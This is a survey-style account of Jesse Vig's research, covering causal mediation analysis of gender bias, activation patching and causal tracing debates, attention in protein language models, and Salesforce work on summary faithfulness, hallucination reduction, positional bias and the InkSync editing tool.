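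Another reviewer noted that the analysis covered bias in nouns but not in verbs such as "cry" and "drive". The team answered that they had chosen verbs that were as neutral as possible, though their templates do include "cried because" and "drove because". A third reviewer asked whether the findings could help build an unbiased model. The team suggested setting the mediators to a neutral value, but said the effect on bias and general performance needed further study.

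The researchers warn that their study covers only English and mainly treats gender as binary. They also replaced each profession with "person" and measured the probability of "they". Those effects were much smaller (7.5 for GPT-2 small) and spread over more layers, which the team took as a sign that the models had not learned a distinct representation of gender-neutral reference. But "they" can also mean a group of people, and the test can't separate the two uses. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) addresses the binary limit more directly, using 8,600 sentences each for feminine, masculine and neutral gender.

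### From mediation to activation patching

Researchers now usually call this kind of experiment activation patching. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, describes it as an application of causal mediation analysis. In its example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher then repeats the Colosseum prompt with one internal value copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts toward "Paris", the copied value carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Vig's indirect effect has the same structure, with "man" and "nurse" in place of the two landmarks.

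Other researchers had altered the internal values of image generators and translation systems before the 2020 study. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, credit Vig's study with making the approach more popular. Belinkov co-wrote both the study and that survey, but researchers without this connection give the study similar prominence. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, cite it as a source for the standard technique, and *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) lists it first among its references for activation patching. An early follow-up, *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021), applied mediation analysis to grammatical agreement.

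Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of the copying matters. Suppose a model needs both component A and component B to give an answer. Correcting A alone achieves nothing in a run where both are wrong, but spoiling A alone ruins the answer in a run where both are right. If either component is enough, correcting A alone restores the answer, and spoiling A alone appears harmless because B still works. Language models contain backup components of this kind, and in one study they made up for about 70% of what was lost.

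Vig's indirect and direct effects correspond to the two directions, since measuring the indirect effect involves inserting a component's changed value and measuring the direct effect involves withholding it. When the two effects add up to the total effect, both directions yield the same estimate of how much the component matters. For GPT-2's attention heads they roughly did, which is some evidence that backups did not seriously distort those results.

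### Locating a fact and editing it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues, again including Belinkov, built explicitly on Vig's study. They looked for where GPT-2 stores facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times. The first run is normal. The second adds random noise to the words "Space Needle", which usually stops the model from answering correctly. The third keeps the noise but restores one internal value from the normal run.

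Across 1,000 facts, the noise reduced the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single state in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. The effects were strongest at the last token of the subject's name, in the middle layers' feed-forward parts, which process each token separately. Meng and colleagues then made the model place the Space Needle in Paris by changing the weights in one such layer. This seemed to confirm that they had found where the model stored the fact.

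Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested that inference on 652 facts in another model, GPT-J. If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best in the layers with the strongest tracing effects. They found almost no relationship between tracing effects and editing success. In layer 6, the default for editing, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). Layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%, because the editing method worked well in nearly every layer they tested.

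This weakens the case for using mediation analysis to decide where to remove bias, which the 2020 team had hoped to do. The measured effects may still be correct, because a component can carry information in normal use without being the best place to change it.

Studies from 2026 mostly support Hase and colleagues. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found a correlation of 0.98 between tracing and editing success across the layers of one model, LLaDA, but also found that the relationship depends on the model. *KnowledgeDebugger* reports that causal tracing located a model's knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is in layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* tested preregistered predictions on five models and two tasks, and found that locating a signal well does not always make it usable for control.

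The noise used in causal tracing may be part of the problem with the method. Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise with swapping in a similar word, the approach they trace to Vig's study. In the largest version of GPT-2, the clear peak around layer 16 mostly disappeared when they swapped words. They recommend swapping because the altered prompt is still ordinary text, while noise may disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the fact being tested.

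Even with a well-chosen swap, the results apply only to the contrast between the two prompts. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a patching score as an average over a set of tests that researchers should specify. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) accepts that experiments like Vig's, unlike probing, provide evidence about interventions, but argues that researchers often claim more than this evidence supports.

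Researchers also disagree about which mediators to use. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Sharkey, Batson and colleagues argue that networks do not naturally divide into neurons and attention heads, since a single neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers now study directions instead, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. Mueller and colleagues keep mediation analysis as their framework but recommend searching for new kinds of mediators, including ones more complex than directions.

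## Salesforce Research, 2020 to 2025

At Salesforce, Vig first applied the 2019 attention analysis to proteins. From 2021 he worked mostly on text generated by language models, especially on faithfulness, the degree to which a summary states only what its source supports. Nazneen Rajani, Caiming Xiong and Chien-Sheng Wu were frequent co-authors, and Philippe Laban and Shafiq Joty joined them in later papers. Vig is the first author of the protein study and of SummVis, a tool for inspecting summaries. Other researchers led most of the later papers, which do not describe his contribution separately.

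### Attention in protein models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, mostly of 20 common types, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. A protein language model treats the chain as text, with each amino acid as a token. Most of these models learn by predicting amino acids hidden during training, without any information about the protein's shape.

In *BERTology Meets Biology*, Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020) asked whether transformers trained on protein sequences attend to the proteins' folded structure. Rajani, Xiong and Richard Socher were among the co-authors, and the paper appeared in 2021 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. The team studied five models with between 94 million and 420 million parameters, which other groups had trained on collections of 31 million to 2.1 billion protein sequences.

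Two amino acids count as being in contact if they are within 8 angstroms (0.8 nanometers) of each other in the folded protein but at least six positions apart in the chain. Using 5,000 sequences, the researchers computed a score for each attention head:

contact share = number of weights above 0.3 that link amino acids in contact ÷ number of all weights above 0.3

Only 1.3% of all pairs are in contact. In TapeBert, the smallest model, 44.7% of the strong weights in head 12-4 (the fourth head of the twelfth layer) linked such pairs. In the best heads of the other four models, the share ranged from 44.5% to 63.2%, and it was highest in the model with the most training data.

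This is stronger evidence than the 2019 result on grammar, where a head could score well just by attending to the previous token. Here such a head would score zero, because neighbors in the chain do not count as contacts. But the 44.7% covers only strong weights in the best of TapeBert's 144 heads, not the model's attention as a whole. Vig and colleagues suggest that contacts are useful for prediction because amino acids that touch are more likely to interact chemically, so one gives information about the other.

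Binding sites, where a protein attaches to other molecules, make up 4.8% of positions, but one TapeBert head, 11-6, directed about half of its strong attention to them. The same head directed 64% to the 0.8% of positions where cells chemically modify the protein after making it. It also gave 83% of its attention to a single amino acid, cysteine, so it may be responding to cysteine rather than to the function of these sites.

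The researchers partly addressed this problem by checking whether heads respond similarly to similar amino acids. For each pair of amino acids, they measured how similarly the two attracted attention across all the heads. They compared the results with BLOSUM62, a standard biological table of how readily one amino acid can replace another. The correlation was 0.73 in TapeBert and −0.02 after they shuffled the attention weights. The heads therefore seem to reflect shared chemical properties as well as the identity of particular amino acids.

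The study also compared attention with the model's internal representations of each amino acid. In tests with probing classifiers, information about contacts built up gradually in the representations over many layers, but appeared in the attention weights only in the last one or two.

Vig and colleagues describe all these analyses as "purely associative". They did not switch off head 12-4 or change its weights, as Vig had done with GPT-2 in the mediation study, so they could not tell whether the head contributes to the model's predictions.

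Their accompanying tool, ProVis, draws attention as lines on a three-dimensional image of the protein. In one example, a head attends to the spot on an HIV enzyme where some drugs bind. Vig hoped displays like this would help biologists discover new relationships, but the paper deals with known ones.

### Comparing a summary with its source

Researchers usually evaluated summarization models by comparing their output with a reference summary, typically written by a person. ROUGE, a common measure, counts shared words and phrases, while BERTScore compares words by meaning. Both give an overall score, which does not show where a summary contains errors, such as hallucinations (statements with no basis in the source).

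Vig, Kryściński and colleagues (2021) released SummVis, an open-source tool that compares a summary with its source word by word. It underlines sequences of words that appear in both texts, using matching colors. It shows summary words that are missing from the source in bold, and missing names in red.

It then compares the texts by meaning. A language model, RoBERTa, turns each token into a list of numbers that reflects its context, and SummVis measures how closely the lists for two tokens point in the same direction (their cosine similarity). If a token in the summary is close enough to one in the source, it gets a dotted underline, and the user can hover over it to see the match. The two comparisons together give four types of summary text:

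| | Similar meaning to the source | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Many shared words** | Extraction: copies the source | Misinterpretation: for example, confuses two senses of a word |
| **Few shared words** | Abstraction: paraphrases the source | Hallucination: adds information that is not in the source |

These types are only a rough guide. A summary that copied a sentence but left out "not" would look much like a faithful copy. The designers knew the similarity scores could be unreliable, so the tool lets users inspect each match.

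In a case study, Vig and his co-authors examined four models' summaries of a first-person news article. Three of the models added names that were not in the article, including "David Wheeler". The reference summary also added one, "Timothy Winslow", perhaps because its writer could see the byline. If the training data had many examples like this, models might learn to invent a name whenever they summarize a first-person article.

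SummVis also showed how BERTScore could miss the error. When the tool compared the models' summaries with the reference, the correct word "man" had a similarity of 0.21 to its closest match in one place and 0.02 in another, while the invented name "David" scored 0.28. But another invented name, "Farai Sevenzo", had negative scores, so BERTScore does not always favor false names. The case study, like the doctor and nurse example in BertViz, suggests hypotheses but does not test them.

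SummVis prepares its data with Robustness Gym, a toolkit that Vig helped develop in 2021. According to Vig's listing in the ACL Anthology, a research archive, the toolkit combines tests using subgroups of the data, altered inputs, separate test sets and adversarial attacks. Another 2021 paper, "Goodwill Hunting", found that most systems for linking names in a text to database entries had trouble with rare names.

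### Training models to hallucinate less

If errors in the training data teach models to hallucinate, the easiest remedy is to remove the bad examples, but this can also discard useful information. In *CaPE*, Choubey, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) tried it on XSum, a collection of news summaries with many such errors. They kept only 50,270 of its 204,017 examples, and the resulting model recovered 42.6% of the names in the reference summaries, down from 53.7%.

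CaPE, short for Contrastive Parameter Ensembling, uses the whole collection. The researchers start with a base model trained on all the examples. They train one copy further on the cleanest examples, to make an "expert", and another on the noisiest, to make an "anti-expert". Then they combine the three models, parameter by parameter:

new parameter = base + α × (expert − anti-expert)

For example, if a parameter is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in the expert and 0.46 in the anti-expert, and α is 0.4, the new value is 0.50 + 0.4 × (0.53 − 0.46) = 0.528. This moves the model toward the expert and away from the anti-expert. The calculation makes sense only because both copies started from the same base model, so their parameters still correspond.

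The team found clean and noisy examples by measuring the share of names in the summary that also appear in the source, and by counting the grammatical links between words in the summary that express something the source does not support.

On XSum, the best version of CaPE raised the share of summaries with no unsupported links from 34.75% to 40.55%. On CNN/DailyMail, a cleaner news collection, it raised the share from 75% to 86.54%. Choubey and colleagues report gains of 16.69% and 15.38%, which are relative to the starting values and equal 5.8 and 11.5 percentage points.

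Both versions used the same measure of unsupported links to choose some of their training data, which could have inflated the result. A version that chose its data only by names still reached 39.13% on XSum and 80.46% on CNN/DailyMail. Much of the improvement therefore does not depend on that overlap.

Human annotators noticed less of a difference when they compared CaPE's summaries with the base model's for 100 articles from each collection. On XSum, they found 19% of CaPE's summaries more faithful, 14% less faithful and the rest unchanged. On CNN/DailyMail, 6% were more faithful and 2% less. With so few articles, the XSum difference could easily be due to chance.

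The value of α sets a trade-off between factual accuracy and overlap with the reference summaries, and the researchers normally chose it so that overlap fell by no more than 1%. With α at 1, the share of XSum summaries without unsupported links rose to 48.78%, but the ROUGE-1 score, which counts shared words, fell from 45.34 to 43.56. CaPE adds at most 14% to training time and does not slow the finished model. It also does not require researchers to know where in the model hallucinations come from, unlike the interventions that Vig and his co-authors had hoped to base on the mediation study.

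Vig worked on two related summarization methods, both from 2022. One trains a second model to shorten a finished summary so that it omits names that aren't in the source, which improved the accuracy of names on XSum by up to 30%. The other writes summaries that answer a particular question. According to Patent Leaderboard's *Jesse Vig*, Salesforce received patents on query-focused summarization in July 2024, text summarization in January 2025 and the CaPE method in July 2025.

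### Long documents and the neglected middle

Language models often use information in the middle of a long input less than information at either end. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (2024), Wan, Vig and colleagues examined whether the models' summaries are also less faithful to the middle. David Wan, a doctoral student at the University of North Carolina, did the work as an intern at Salesforce, and the paper appeared at a conference in 2025.

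The researchers first needed an automatic way to judge faithfulness, so they tested candidates on eight collections of summaries that people had already checked. GPT-4o agreed most closely with the human judgments when it read the whole source, but its balanced accuracy was only 64.1%, where guessing would give 50%. MiniCheck, a smaller model built for checking facts, reached 63.3%. They chose MiniCheck for most of the study because it was cheaper and almost as accurate. It also checked each document separately, so the order of the documents could not affect its results.

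The researchers used MiniCheck to score how well each source document supported each sentence in a summary, then assigned the sentence to the document with the highest score. Without this step, a perfect summary could look unfaithful. For example, if each of its five sentences summarized a different document, only a fifth of the summary would be faithful to any single document.

The study used six data sets, four of them with five documents or sections per input. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, and two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Mixtral. For SummHay, with 100 documents and about 88,000 words per input, it reused existing summaries from GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

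Summaries were generally most faithful to the first and last documents, particularly for scientific papers and news. But Mixtral's summaries mostly favored the beginning, and Gemini's on SummHay were more faithful to the middle than to the ends.

The team also moved the most important documents around and had GPT-4o summarize the result. This table gives the faithfulness scores, out of 100:

| Data set | Original order | Most important first | Most important in the middle | Most important last |
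|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv (scientific papers) | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| MultiNews (news) | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| MultiXScience (abstracts) | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay (100 documents) | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

Wan and colleagues' results show that the order of documents affects how faithful models are, sometimes a lot. On MultiNews and MultiXScience, models were less faithful when the important documents were in the middle, but on ArXiv and PubMed the middle position gave the best scores. The researchers conclude that the middle position makes models less faithful, and point out that scores moved furthest from the original there, by 4.3 points on average, compared with 3.4 at the beginning and 3.2 at the end. But this average counts improvements as well as declines, so it doesn't show that the middle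 is always worst.

Input length may explain some of the variation. When the researchers added documents one at a time, faithfulness on ArXiv and PubMed first fell and then recovered. They suggest that beyond a certain length, models begin to focus on the end of the input, which would fit the high score on SummHay when the important documents came last.

They then tried several remedies with GPT-4o. Telling the model to focus on the beginning or end improved faithfulness to that part. Telling it to focus on the middle helped on two data sets, but on PubMed, telling it to focus on the beginning worked better for the middle.

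More elaborate methods did worse than the ordinary prompt on every data set. One summarized each document separately and merged the results. Another updated a running summary after each document, but the model tended either to keep its summary of the first document or to replace it with a summary of the last. A third summarized the documents in every possible order and combined the results. The researchers had not carefully tuned the prompts, so these methods might improve with more tuning. The study also tested only models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

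### Letting writers check each edit

CaPE is designed to prevent errors before a model writes anything. InkSync, a text editor, helps people catch errors afterward. Laban, Vig and colleagues developed it with Marti Hearst of UC Berkeley and described it in *Beyond the Chat* (2023). In their survey of 64 professionals, about 80% had used a chatbot to edit documents. A chatbot usually returns a complete new draft, and the writer has to work out what changed. Most respondents copied the changes they wanted into their own draft by hand, but 17% said they used the new version as it was.

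InkSync shows each suggested change inside the document, and the writer accepts or dismisses it. The language model returns every edit in a fixed format with the exact text to replace, the new text and a flag for new information. If the text to replace does not appear in the draft, InkSync discards the edit.

A model can invent facts while it improves the style. Of 200 documents from the team's first user study, 28% contained minor factual errors and 12% contained major ones. InkSync therefore warns the writer when an edit adds information and offers search queries for checking it. Another person can later audit the document in a view that marks all the text that came from the model. The audit can catch additions that the warning misses because the model did not flag them.

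In a second study, the checking step led people to accept 44% fewer inaccurate edits, and auditing caught as many as 73% of inaccurate edits. The participants were editing sales emails, so the figures may not apply to longer or more technical documents. Like Movie Tuner, the design let people respond to each suggestion and make the final choice.

Vig contributed to two other 2023 papers on how models edit text and follow instructions. SWiPE is a data set of 5,000 pairs of ordinary and simplified Wikipedia articles, with labels for more than 40,000 individual edits. "Did You Read the Instructions?" found that researchers could remove 60% of the tokens from task definitions without making models perform worse.

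### The 2023 tutorial and Vig's current position

In December 2023, Vig co-taught a tutorial at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing. In the tutorial's outline, *NLP+Vis*, Joty, Hoque and Vig (2023) argue that language research and visualization research should be much more closely integrated. Language models can answer questions about charts or describe them for people who cannot see them, and visualization can help researchers understand language models.

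The outline is the broadest published statement of Vig's approach, although he wrote it with Joty and Enamul Hoque of York University. It presents interactive displays as a way to learn how a model works internally and explain individual predictions. It also sets aside time for the "limitations and common pitfalls" of using them for interpretability, which is consistent with Vig's caution about attention in the BertViz documentation.

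The outline also comes closest of these papers to expressing a view on AI safety. Joty and colleagues warn briefly, without proposing a policy, that people could use the models to spread misinformation and that publishing model output without correcting its factual errors could mislead the public.

At the time, Vig was a lead research scientist at Salesforce. The latest first-hand evidence that he worked there is the Salesforce address on the October 2024 version of the positional bias paper. An undated me.sh profile, *Jesse Vig*, also describes him as a research scientist there. The ACL Anthology lists no papers by Vig after 2025, but it covers only language-processing research.
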